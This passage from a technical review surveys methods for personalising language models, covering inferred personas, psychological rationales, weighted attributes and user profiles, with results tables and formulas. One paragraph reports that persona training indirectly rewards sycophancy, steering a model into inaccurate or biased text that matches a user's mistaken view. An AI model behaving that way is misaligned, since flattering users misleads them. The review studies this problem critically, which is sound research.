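They report it multiplied by 100, so 0 means no overall difference and +100 means winning every decided comparison on both counts. On BeaverTails, with borrowed personas, the tailored model won 72.1% of the personalisation comparisons, tied 18.2% and lost 9.6%. For quality, the figures were 36.7%, 24.4% and 38.9%. This gives

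$$p = \frac{72.1}{72.1 + 9.6} = 0.882, \qquad q = \frac{36.7}{36.7 + 38.9} = 0.485$$

$$\Delta PQ = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.765 - 0.029) = 0.368$$

or +36.8. The whole gain comes from personalisation, with a very small loss of quality. The same average can hide a much worse trade. On the Anthropic conversations, the tailored model won on personalisation by 55.8% to 19.2% but lost on quality by 49.4% to 25.4%, and still scored +8.4. Some loss is to be expected, since an answer written for one kind of person appeals to fewer people, and Prometheus judged quality without seeing the persona. Its personalisation verdicts were also rough. They agreed with those of two of the paper's authors 62% of the time, where guessing would give 33%.

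The baseline in these comparisons was a plain DPO model that never saw the persona, so it could match the persona only by luck.

### Why rejected personas are the harder test

A fairer opponent is a plain DPO model with the persona added to its prompt. This model can satisfy a common taste while ignoring the persona. If most annotators liked thorough answers, training has already made the model thorough, and a persona that asks for thoroughness changes nothing. A persona that wants two sentences forces the model to depart from its habits. Balepur and colleagues therefore expected tailoring to help more with rejected personas, and measured its gain over the plain model:

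| Test | ΔPQ, chosen personas | ΔPQ, rejected personas |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, borrowed personas | +21.3 | +17.9 |
| BeaverTails, personas from the test pair | +12.5 | +21.3 |
| Anthropic conversations, borrowed personas | +3.3 | +35.6 |
| Anthropic conversations, personas from the test pair | +9.4 | +28.6 |
| Memory aids, borrowed personas | +20.7 | +13.3 |

The researchers report a mean gain of 23.7 for rejected personas and 13.4 for chosen ones, although the five rejected results average 23.3. Almost all of the difference between rejected and chosen personas comes from the Anthropic conversations. Without them, the averages are 17.5 for rejected personas and 18.2 for chosen ones. Models trained on the Anthropic dataset also sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. When the researchers removed these outputs, tailoring still helped with rejected personas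 (+14.4 and +20.2) but did worse than plain DPO with chosen ones (−10.4 and −11.9). Rejected personas are a harder test in principle, but only one of the three datasets clearly shows this.

Even if rejected personas describe real tastes, using the rejected responses as training data for those tastes helped little, and with DPO it often did harm. A persona can explain why someone would prefer one of two responses even when neither is what that person would like best. One rejected BeaverTails answer sends a user who wants legal advice about injury prevention to the website of the CDC, the American public-health agency. A person in a hurry might prefer it to a long answer, but would be better off with a short answer that names a suitable source. DPO teaches the model to imitate whatever distinguishes the preferred response, including its faults.

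The results on the Anthropic conversations show the cost. Each row compares a tailored model, tested with rejected personas, against plain DPO without personas:

| Personas used in training | Personalisation, won / lost | Quality, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen only | 66.6% / 11.8% | 25.2% / 47.6% |
| Chosen and rejected | 76.6% / 8.2% | 9.6% / 72.2% |

Adding the rejected responses made the model follow personas more closely but made its answers much worse. Balepur and colleagues trained their main models only on the chosen personas and kept the rejected ones for testing.

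### Personas that users wrote, and personas a model should ignore

Eight students then wrote 144 personas for twelve questions that students might ask, such as how to search for a job. Each student, rather than a judge model, rated the answers to their own personas from 1 to 5. On the BeaverTails questions, they found the tailored model clearly more personalised than plain DPO and just as good at answering the question. On the Anthropic questions, a small gain in personalisation came with a smaller loss in how well the model answered. Some of what the model learned from machine-written personas therefore carried over to personas written by people. However, the students had stated what they wanted, so the trial did not test whether a model can infer it from their choices.

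In every training example, the persona was relevant and harmless, and following it led towards the chosen response, so the model never learned when to ignore one. Balepur and colleagues found that irrelevant personas made its answers worse, and that a persona could steer it into inaccurate or biased text. The training indirectly rewards this sycophancy. A user who already holds a mistaken view and asks for information to match is likely to get it. The researchers suggest adding personas that the model should decline to follow, or screening personas for harm before they reach the model, but they tested neither.

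### Explaining a person's earlier judgements

A persona inferred from one pair describes nobody in particular. Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, start instead with real people, using their demographic details and a few of their past judgements. Their method, PB&J (short for Psychology of Behavior and Judgments), has a model write a possible reason for each judgement and adds the reasons to that person's user profile. With $D$ for the demographics, $j$ for a judgement and $r_j$ for the invented reason, the profile becomes

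$$Q = \big(D,\ \{(j, r_j)\}\big)$$

and a model with $Q$ in its prompt predicts how the person will answer a new question. The method requires no training.

The writer model can explain a judgement freely or follow a psychological scaffold, meaning instructions based on an established theory. One scaffold uses the Big Five personality traits, such as extroversion. Another uses Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which include achievement and security. A third uses primal world beliefs, or whether someone sees the world as safe, enticing and full of purpose. Joshi and colleagues also tried asking the model for life experiences. In one case, it explained an older man's dissatisfaction with his job by inventing a career in which he had moved from manual labour to community work and then grown tired of the paperwork.

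They tested PB&J on survey answers from 750 Americans and film ratings from 100 users of the website MovieLens. Each profile contained eight judgements, and GPT-4 predicted ten more. Its accuracy was:

| Profile | Survey answers | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 45.7% | 35.3% |
| Demographics and judgements | 49.6% | 34.8% |
| The same, with free-form reasons | 53.7% | 24.8% |
| The same, with reasons from Schwartz's values | 53.5% | 39.9% |
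| The same, with reasons from world beliefs | 54.4% | 38.0% |

For the survey, any kind of reason helped, and the choice of scaffold made little difference. For films, free-form reasons lowered accuracy by ten percentage points, while two of the scaffolds raised it.

Like other machine-written rationales, the invented reasons add no evidence about the person and can only help the predicting model make better use of what it already has. Presentation alone can have a large effect. When Joshi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the demographics and judgements, it got 32.1% of the survey answers right with a first-person prompt and 49.6% with a third-person one. That difference is more than three times the gain from the best scaffold. The table uses the better version, so the comparison is fair, but a gain of five points could still come partly from wording. Format may also explain a result in *Inverse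 Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), where personas inferred from web browsing predicted people's actions better than personas built from interviews and personality tests, by a relative 50.6% with one model. The researchers warn that the inferred personas may simply have been in a format closer to the prediction task, and that the result does not show a better understanding of the user.

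Joshi and colleagues also compared machine-written reasons with people's own. They asked 100 people 30 survey questions and had them explain their answers to nine. GPT-4 then predicted the other 21 answers. It was right 39.4% of the time without reasons, 46.7% with machine-written reasons based on world beliefs, and 48.5% with the people's own reasons. The last two figures do not differ significantly, and the machine-written reasons gave roughly four-fifths of the improvement that the people's own did. They were also three times as long, at 124 tokens against 41.

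The model's reason for an opinion could be very different from the person's own. One person thought medical treatments were worth their cost because the radio host Garrison Keillor had a heart valve replaced and kept entertaining audiences for another 20 years. The model's explanation for the same opinion was a belief in a safe and cooperative world. Joshi and colleagues caution against treating an invented reason as the person's own.

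### Training on reasons for a whole population

PB&J adds its reasons when the model is already in use. In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained models on similar reasons, aiming to represent a country's population instead of one person. They trained a separate Llama 8B model for each of the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy, on 92,000 to 193,000 preference pairs per country. Each pair came with the annotator's age group, gender, ethnicity, education and political leaning. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote rationales based on five theories, or constructs: the three that PB&J used, plus moral foundations (such as care and fairness) and Hofstede's cultural dimensions (such as how far a society puts the group before the individual).

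Dey and colleagues told Qwen whether the annotator had chosen each response and had it explain why. They then placed each rationale before its response and trained with DPO, but excluded the rationale's tokens from the loss. They did this because many explanations fit any one choice, and the model might otherwise learn arbitrary wording. The rationale therefore serves only as context during training, whereas Just and colleagues train the model to write it. In use, Dey and colleagues' model writes its own rationale before it answers.

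The rationales used in training argue for the chosen responses and criticise the rejected ones, so the model can tell from a rationale whether a response was chosen. This is a weakness because the model later has to work that out itself. Neither stage of training directly teaches it to write good rationales, although Dey and colleagues show examples in which its rationales cover all five constructs.

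To test the models, the researchers simulated people from each country and compared their combined answers with real data on personality, culture, values and morality. A score of 1 would be a perfect match:

| Country | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no extra training | DPO without rationales | DPO with generic rationales | DPO with construct rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.642 | 0.683 | 0.699 | 0.726 |
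| India | 0.646 | 0.653 | 0.676 | 0.738 |
| Brazil | 0.592 | 0.588 | 0.600 | 0.618 |
| France | 0.634 | 0.613 | 0.632 | 0.647 |
| Italy | 0.643 | 0.590 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

The full method beat Gemini, the strongest baseline, by an average of 8.59% in relative terms. The comparison with generic rationales is more informative because it isolates what the psychological theories add. They added most in Italy and India, while in France and Brazil the difference was within the margin of error. When the results were split by topic, the full method was best in 16 of 20 cases. Three of the four exceptions concerned morality, where Gemini did better in Brazil and France and generic rationales did better in India.

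Dey and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict which of two responses an individual would prefer. Accuracy was 66.9% for the model trained with construct rationales, compared with 64.5% for Gemini and 62.3% for Llama before training. The model trained with generic rationales scored 53.3%, barely better than guessing and worse than the untrained model, so something evidently went wrong in that version. They did not report results for plain DPO on this test, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the rationales and how much from the preference data. They also had two people rate the quality of the rationales, but published only how well the raters agreed.

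### When a persona becomes a stereotype

A model prompted to infer what kind of person made a choice can easily describe that person by nationality, ethnicity or age. Balepur and colleagues instructed their models to describe needs and interests, and saw no protected attributes, such as race, in the personas. The other two methods give the writer model demographic details, which it uses. Between 89% and 99% of the PB&J reasons mention at least one of these details, depending on the scaffold.

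In one PALMs training example, a young Hispanic or Latino graduate in the United States asks how to keep a routine with ADHD. He prefers an answer that recommends flexibility to one that recommends a fixed schedule. The simplest explanation is that he finds fixed schedules hard to keep, but one of the rationales is that his cultural background may value collective over individual achievement. In another example, a woman in India wants to learn photography and prefers themed challenges and workshops to keeping a logbook. The rationale given is an Indian regard for community and mentors. If she had preferred the logbook, the model would have had to explain that choice using the same demographic details.

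Population scores can miss this kind of error because they compare only the overall mix of answers. Suppose a country has equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women agree with some statement. A model that predicts that every man agrees and every woman disagrees gets the national figure of 50% right, but it is wrong about 40% of individuals. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as one population hides regional, linguistic and economic differences. They also translated all non-English data into English, which may have removed some culturally distinctive content. Joshi and colleagues report that PB&J improved accuracy in every demographic group they examined, but a group's average accuracy can rise even if the model stereotypes its less typical members.

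Leaving out demographics reduces the risk of stereotyping but also lowers accuracy. With judgements alone, GPT-4 correctly predicted 33.6% of the survey answers. Reasons based on world beliefs raised this to about 45%, nine percentage points below the result with demographics included. A researcher simulating a survey might accept the stereotyping to gain those nine points. An assistant serving one user has less need to, because it can show the user the persona and ask whether it is right.

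## Breaking a preference into weighted attributes

Attribute weights represent a person's tastes as numbers rather than as the written description used in a persona. The idea comes from research on how people make decisions. In multi-attribute decision making, people break an option down into properties, judge it on each one, and weight the properties according to the situation. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of humour, which people value highly in stand-up comedy and much less in a news report.

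### How the same pair can divide two users

The simplest version gives each user one fixed weight per attribute. Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, have a small language model score every response from 1 to 5 on 20 attributes. The total score of response $r$ to question $q$ for user $u$ is then

$$R^{(u)}(q,r) = \sum_{f} \lambda^{(u)}_f\, \phi_f(q,r)$$

where $\phi_f(q,r)$ is the response's score on attribute $f$ and $\lambda^{(u)}_f$ is the weight that the user puts on it. The attribute scores are the same for everyone, so each new user adds only 20 numbers. Thonet and colleagues fit them to the user's answers to a questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions.

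Two imaginary users, C and D, judge answers on two attributes, brevity and detail. A short answer scores 4 for brevity and 1 for detail, and a long answer scores the reverse. C weights brevity at 0.8 and detail at 0.3, while D weights brevity at 0.2 and detail at 0.7.

| User | Score of short answer | Score of long answer | Chance of choosing the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.8 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.5 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.0 | 82% |
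| D | 0.2 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.0 | 18% |

Both users like both attributes and disagree only about which matters more. The weights also predict choices that neither user has made yet. Given a choice between the short answer and a medium one that scores 3 on both attributes, C should pick the short answer 55% of the time and D 23%.

Fixed weights leave out the influence of the situation. If C asks about the side effects of a medicine, and the weight on detail rises from 0.3 to 0.9, C picks the short answer over the long one only 43% of the time. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, allow for both kinds of variation. They fitted a model to about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Its weights on style have the form

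$$\beta_{ip} = \beta_0 + B h_p + \nu_i$$

where $\beta_0$ holds the average weights, $h_p$ describes prompt $p$, $B$ says how prompts shift the weights, and $\nu_i$ is the amount by which user $i$ departs from the average. Accuracy mattered most overall, but users differed widely in how much they valued it, and also in their taste for length and tables.

Fradkin and colleagues then used the fitted model to predict how often a system that picked each answer from those of ten chatbots would beat the best single chatbot. The predicted rate was 54% if the system picked by the prompt alone and 65% if it also used the user's weights.

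### PrefPalette: isolating one attribute at a time

PrefPalette learns how much weight each Reddit community gives to 19 attributes, using votes on comments as evidence of what the community likes. Nine of the attributes concern style and manner: formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humour and empathy. The other ten are Schwartz's basic values, which include stimulation and hedonism.

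Votes don't come with ratings for formality or humour, and in ordinary comments the attributes are hard to separate, since a formal comment may also be long and polite. Li and colleagues therefore had a large model, Llama 3 405B, rewrite comments at five levels of one attribute. If $y_{a,l}$ is comment $y$ rewritten to have level $l$ of attribute $a$, the rewrite should satisfy

$$s(y_{a,l}) \approx s(y), \qquad A_a(y_{a,l}) \approx l, \qquad A_k(y_{a,l}) \approx A_k(y) \;\text{ for every other attribute } k$$

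where $s$ is the comment's basic meaning and $A_a$ is the intensity of attribute $a$. In one example, a comment says that people rarely talk about a certain medical symptom. The least supportive version scolds readers for joking about it, and the most supportive one thanks the person who raised it.

Five versions of a comment make ten pairs, and 100 comments from each of 680 communities give 680,000 pairs per attribute. For each attribute, a small model with one billion parameters learns to tell which version has the higher level. With $l_2$ higher than $l_1$, it minimises

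$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_a(y_{a,l_2}) - r_a(y_{a,l_1})\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss from ordinary preference training, except that the winner is the version with more of the attribute, whether or not people prefer it. The 19 small models picked the right version in 98.4% to 100% of new pairs.

### Combining the 19 attributes

In the second stage, a preference model reads a post and a comment and represents them as a vector, $h$. Each attribute model reads the comment too and supplies its own internal vector, $h_i$, which contains more information than a single score. An attention mechanism then decides how much of each vector to use:

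$$e_i = w^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 h + b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{e_i}}{\sum_k e^{e_k}}, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{19} \alpha_i h_i$$

The model learns $w$, $W_1$, $W_2$, $b$ and $\gamma$ during training. The attention weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and add up to 1, so equal weights for all 19 attributes would be 0.053 each. Because $e_i$ depends on $h$, the weights can change from one comment to the next. A final layer turns $h_{\text{new}}$ into a score, and training adjusts the model to give the higher score to the comment with more net votes.

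Averaging the attention weights over a community's comments gives that community's profile. Verbosity and stimulation had the highest weights for r/AskHistorians, where readers expect long, well-researched answers. Sarcasm and directness were highest for r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories of following bad orders to the letter.

Running 19 extra models on every comment is expensive, so Li and colleagues gradually withdraw them during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the attribute vectors are missing with probability

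$$p(t) = \min\left(0.8,\; \frac{t}{0.75\,T}\right)$$

The probability of withholding the attribute vectors from the preference model reaches 0.8 after 60% of the training and stays there. The model learns to pick up the relevant patterns from the text itself, so the system can be used without the attribute models. But then there are no attention weights to inspect, and the community profiles describe only the version that includes the attribute models.

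### How much the attributes add

Li and colleagues tested whether PrefPalette could tell which of two comments had received more net votes. Average accuracy over 45 communities was:

| Model | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | A prompt, with no training on the votes | 57.9% |
| Dialog-RPT | Votes | 80.9% |
| ValueScope | Votes and time information | 83.7% |
| PrefPalette-Score | Adds attribute scores as text | 84.0% |
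| PrefPalette | Adds attribute vectors, with attention | 84.9% |

The paper's headline 46.6% improvement over GPT-4o is a relative gain, $(84.9 - 57.9)/57.9$. The absolute gain is 27 percentage points, and most of it comes from training on the votes. Dialog-RPT, a small model with no attributes, beats GPT-4o by 23 points. PrefPalette scores 83.7% without its attributes, so the attributes add 1.2 points and remove about one error in fourteen.

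Time information added 2.8 points, more than twice as much as the attributes. A comment posted early has longer to collect votes, so part of what these models predict has little to do with what the community values. The attributes helped more in some communities, raising accuracy on r/humor from 87.3% to 91.4%. When Li and colleagues trained on comments from 2022 and tested on comments from January 2023, PrefPalette's accuracy fell to 69.3%, still slightly above ValueScope's 68.0%.

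### Finding attributes in the data

PrefPalette can only weigh attributes its designers thought of. *EXACT* (2026) has the same restriction because it searches a fixed list for the few attributes that make a user's past choices most likely under the Bradley-Terry model. It then adds descriptions of those attributes to the prompt. Thonet and colleagues instead show GPT-4o their whole questionnaire, without anyone's choices, and ask it which attributes distinguish the responses.

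*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, a method that finds attributes without asking a language model to guess them. It starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives 1,536 numbers that capture how the two differ, but a person can't interpret them.

A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, makes the difference readable. It compresses the 1,536 numbers into 32, called features, and is trained to reconstruct the original numbers from them. It can use only about four of the 32 features for any pair, so each feature tends to stand for one difference that recurs across many pairs, such as the use of emojis. A positive value means the first response has more of it, and a negative value means the second does. For each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs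 with large values and describes the difference between the responses, and a smaller model checks the description on 300 other pairs. On average, about 20 of the 32 descriptions pass.

Only then does WIMHF look at which responses people chose. For feature $j$ and annotator $a$, the model is

$$P(\text{first response chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a}\, z_j + \gamma\, \ell), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

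where $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, $\beta_j$ is the average weight across annotators and $\tau_j$ measures how much their weights vary. In Community Alignment, a dataset that records who made each choice, the most divisive feature by far was writing in paragraphs instead of lists. Its average weight was −0.37, so most people preferred lists, but $\tau_j$ was 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

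To personalise this weight from a few examples, the method starts with the average across annotators and adjusts it for each person only as far as their choices justify. With 16 conversations per person, this raised a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 1.1%. The gain is small, but developers can choose which weights to personalise. For example, they could personalise formatting but not political features, which would avoid showing people only views they already hold.

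WIMHF also found preferences that PrefPalette's list doesn't cover. On Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, often because the alternative was harmful content that the voter had asked for. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 clearest cases, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Across five datasets, WIMHF's features provided only about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that a full reward model achieved, ranging from 93% on Arena to 30% on a dataset of conversations with an Anthropic assistant.

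### Reducing thousands of reasons to 21

Another way to find attributes is to collect possible reasons and group them. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, gave GPT-4o 18,319 choices from Arena and asked for the likely stylistic reasons behind each. It produced 4,469 labels, which it merged into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the choices. A choice could fall into several categories, and the most common were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

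More than 89% of the 4,469 labels belong to one of these 21 categories. The paper's abstract describes this as capturing over 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals. But the calculation doesn't compare individuals, so it can't show that 21 weights would be enough to describe how people differ.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 50 people why someone else had preferred the winning response in a pair. Given six options, they selected GPT-4o's reason over 70% of the time and "other reasons" about 8% of the time. Like GPT-4o, they were explaining a stranger's choice, so their agreement shows that the reasons are plausible but not that they were the voters' actual reasons.

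The categories can still be useful for comparing and training models. GPT-4 ranked first overall on these votes, but GPT-3.5 ranked first when the researchers counted only choices attributed to conciseness. Training a model on those choices made its responses 60% shorter.

### When attributes occur together

User A's choices couldn't separate the weights on formality, length and sourcing, and the same problem can give user C the wrong profile. Suppose every pair that C sees contrasts a short, sparse answer with a long, detailed one, with the scores given earlier. C's choices then show only that the weight on brevity is 0.5 higher than the weight on detail. Developers often add a penalty that favours small weights, which here would give about 0.25 for brevity and −0.25 for detail. A profile built from these weights would say that C dislikes detail, although C's true weight on it is 0.3. It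 would also predict that C picks the short answer over the medium one 68% of the time, when the true rate is 55%.

Movva and colleagues found that responses emphasising environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower in the Community Alignment dataset. In the examples they examined, the user hadn't asked about sustainability, so mentioning it made the answer less relevant. The annotators probably weren't hostile to the subject, since three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise the topic even for someone who asks about it.

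PrefPalette's rewrites are meant to avoid this problem by changing one attribute at a time, but language models rarely manage that. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors when they asked it to change only the sentiment of a text. Comparing the original with the rewrite would mix the effect of sentiment with that of better spelling. So they have the model rewrite the text again to restore the original sentiment, then compare the two rewrites, which both have corrected spelling.

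PrefPalette also compares rewrites with each other, which cancels out changes common to all of them but not changes that vary with the level of the attribute. In the example about the medical symptom, the most supportive version is also much more polite and empathetic than the least supportive one, and politeness and empathy are two of the other 18 attributes. The small models' accuracy of over 98% doesn't rule out this overlap, because the test pairs came from the same rewriting process.

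### Letting users correct the weights

User C could easily say that "dislikes detail" is wrong. *From Weights to Words* (July 2026) describes a system that asks for such corrections. A language model lists possible reasons and condenses them into 10 or 15 named attributes for a subject, such as "action intensity" and "emotional depth" for films. The model then compares options on each attribute, and a regression finds the direction in the embeddings that best matches the model's judgements for that attribute. An option's position along each direction gives its score on that attribute.

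After each choice, the system shows the user three sentences about the attributes on which the options differed most, such as "You aren't into action intensity". In one version, the user keeps or removes each sentence. In the other, the user can move it to any of five levels, which for films run from "prefer to skip" to "love". Averaging these responses gives a set of weights, $\bar\theta$, which the system combines with the choices by minimising

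$$-\sum_t \log \sigma(u_t^\top \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

$\theta$ holds the user's weights, and $u_t$ is the chosen option's attribute scores minus the other option's in choice $t$. The first term fits the weights to the user's choices, the second keeps them small, and the third pulls them towards the values expressed by the edited sentences, more strongly as $\mu$ increases. Each sentence corresponds to one number in the model, unlike the sentences in a free-text profile, so editing it has a definite effect.

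The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, with 20 choices each. They measured how accurately the model predicted choices that they had left out when fitting it:

| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named attributes instead of random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding edits: keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
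| Adding edits: five levels | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

All of these gains are statistically significant, and the small loss is not. Using named attributes made the largest difference, even before any edits. Edits helped most after only a few choices, and less as choices accumulated.

The gains from editing also depend on how much weight the edits are given. The table uses values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ that the researchers selected afterwards, using data from other participants. With the values used during the experiment, editing added 1.8 and 1.1 points for dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 for films, and only the 1.8-point gain was significant. The interface may have limited what the edits could add because it preselected a level for each sentence, so someone who accepted every suggestion would have returned the model's own guesses.

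Participants liked the edited summaries whether or not the edits improved the predictions. For films, people who could keep or remove sentences clearly preferred the summary that included their edits, although those edits hadn't made the model more accurate. A user's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that the profile will predict their choices.

The experiments didn't cover chatbot answers. The researchers found 15 attributes for them, including conciseness, structure and depth. These accounted for only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for the 10 attributes used for films or dilemmas. Editing might help less with chatbot answers if the named attributes leave out more of what matters to users.

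### Attention weights and missing attributes

PrefPalette's attention weights look like the weights for users C and D, but they don't show whether a community likes or dislikes an attribute. A negative weight on sarcasm would show dislike, but attention weights are never negative, so a high one could mean that the community loves sarcasm or punishes it. According to *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022), a faithful explanation has to give the direction of a feature's effect as well as its importance.

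Attention weights can also be a poor guide to importance. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reports that, in one film review, the weights correlated only weakly with a direct measure of how much each input affected the output. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed a model's predictions. The paper studied attention over words in older models, so it doesn't prove that PrefPalette's weights are misleading, but it means they need checking.

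Li and colleagues checked the attention weights in r/AskHistorians. They used four annotators and 100 pairs of comments for each of three attributes, and measured verbosity by character count. Attributes with high attention weights correlated positively with votes, while those with low weights had correlations near or below zero. The correlation for verbosity was 0.12, so length alone accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in votes.

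PrefPalette's worked examples show how easily a reader can read a plausible explanation into the weights. In one r/confession post, someone admits to stealing from their grandmother's house, and PrefPalette correctly predicts which reply got more votes. The paper credits an emphasis on empathy and supportiveness, but the three attributes it lists as most influential are stimulation, directness and hedonism. It lists the same three, with identical scores, for another r/confession post where the prediction was wrong.

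No method can weigh an attribute missing from its list. Discovering attributes automatically reduces this problem but requires responses that differ on the relevant attribute. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, users' choices can't reveal a preference for traditional ones. Asking users what to add won't identify every missing attribute either, because people's ratings can depend on features they don't name.

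The most important omission is accuracy, which mattered more than any other attribute in Fradkin and colleagues' analysis. It isn't among PrefPalette's 19 attributes, nor among the 15 that *From Weights to Words* lists for chatbot answers. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from their data, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. If a user chose a long answer because the short one was wrong, all three methods could record a preference for detail.

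## Inferring one user's reasons from a history of choices

One choice rarely shows whether a person wanted detail or just a correct answer, but several choices by the same person can narrow down the reasons. Suppose user A chooses a formal, well-sourced answer, and formality and sources are equally likely reasons. If A then picks a formal answer without sources over a casual one with them, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of formality, based on the earlier rates of 90% and 10%. Another such choice raises the odds to 81 to 1.

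Most methods for explaining a user's history follow roughly the same steps. A language model reads some of the user's past choices or writing and proposes reasons for them. The system checks these reasons against other things the same user chose or wrote, and drops those that don't fit. It then condenses the remaining reasons into a short user profile, which it adds to the prompt for the user's next request or gives to a reward model. The check can't distinguish between reasons that predict the same choices.

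### Proposing, splitting and checking reasons

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of this procedure. It learns from a user's writing instead of preference pairs. The system drafts a summary or an email using the preferences it has inferred so far, then compares the draft with what the user wrote from the same material. GPT-4o proposes preferences that would explain the difference, and the system drafts again, up to three times for each example.

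PREDICT splits compound preferences into parts. A taste for emojis and conditional sentences becomes two preferences, so an error about one doesn't count against the other. A model then rates how well each preference fits the user's other examples, from −2 for a strong contradiction to +2 for strong confirmation. PREDICT drops any preference that averages below 0.25 over at least two examples. This includes preferences that the other examples neither confirm nor contradict, because they average zero.

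In the writing tests, GPT-4o played the users, each with a hidden set of preferences and five examples. On a scale where 0 means writing with no knowledge of the user and 100 means writing with the true preferences, the results were:

| Information about the user | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences from CIPHER, an earlier method without the checks | 29 | 35 |
| Preferences from PREDICT | 72 | 75 |
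| The user's earlier texts | 81 | 75 |
| Preferences from PREDICT and the earlier texts | 89 | 93 |

Checking preferences against other examples added 1.6 points for summaries and 5.2 for emails. Splitting the preferences had no clear effect on the writing. Showing the model the user's earlier texts worked at least as well as giving it the inferred preferences, but used about ten times as many tokens per request. The texts conveyed a format, such as a screenplay, better than the preferences did, but were worse at conveying a tone, such as sharp criticism.

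### Keeping the reasons that predict other choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to preference pairs, typically 5 to 15 per user. A language model is given a prompt and two responses, but not the user's choice. It predicts which response the user prefers and explains why, and the system discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong. The system repeats this for ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best helps a judge model predict held-out choices by the same user.

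The language model then turns those explanations into a user profile, which Ryan and colleagues call a synthetic persona. The system repeats the earlier search for the most informative past choices, this time with the profile in the prompt. Finally, the judge model receives the profile, these choices and their explanations.

Filtering by predictive success is weak when a user has made few choices. Suppose the system holds back three. A set of explanations no better than a coin toss will predict all three correctly one time in eight. The chance that at least one of ten such sets does so is

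$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{10} = 0.74$$

if their predictions are independent. With ten choices held back, the figure falls to about 1%.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on 131 Arena users, with a median of seven pairs each, and on 723 users from PRISM, an international dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects. They kept only pairs on which five judge models tended to disagree, which makes the test hard. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, accuracy was:

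| Information about the user | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Profile | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices, with explanations | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Both | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The margins of error are about four percentage points for Arena and just over one for PRISM. With this model, the whole gain came from the examples, but a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, did benefit from profiles. When it wrote them using instructions that Ryan and colleagues had optimised with the 70B model, its accuracy on Arena rose from 53.7% to 59.2% with a profile, and to 61.6% with both a profile and examples.

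On Arena, five choices per user were enough to beat the judge given no information about the user, and each further choice, up to 15, added about 0.8 points. But a pooled reward model, fine-tuned on thousands of other people's choices, reached 71.5% on Arena and 63.5% on PRISM, and adding profiles to it changed these figures by less than one point. When such data exist, they predict a user's choices better than reasons inferred from a few of their own.

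### Training a model to write useful profiles

PREDICT and SynthesizeMe use a general-purpose model to write the profile and then filter its output. Other methods train the model that writes the profile. *RLPF* (2024), for example, gives a summary of a user's past activities a reward of 1 if a second model can predict the user's next activity from it, and 0 otherwise.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, use preference pairs and a graded reward. One model reads the user's history and writes a summary, $z$. Another model answers prompts with the summary in view. The loss is DPO's, with the summary added:

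$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r_z(y_c) - r_z(y_r)\big), \qquad r_z(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

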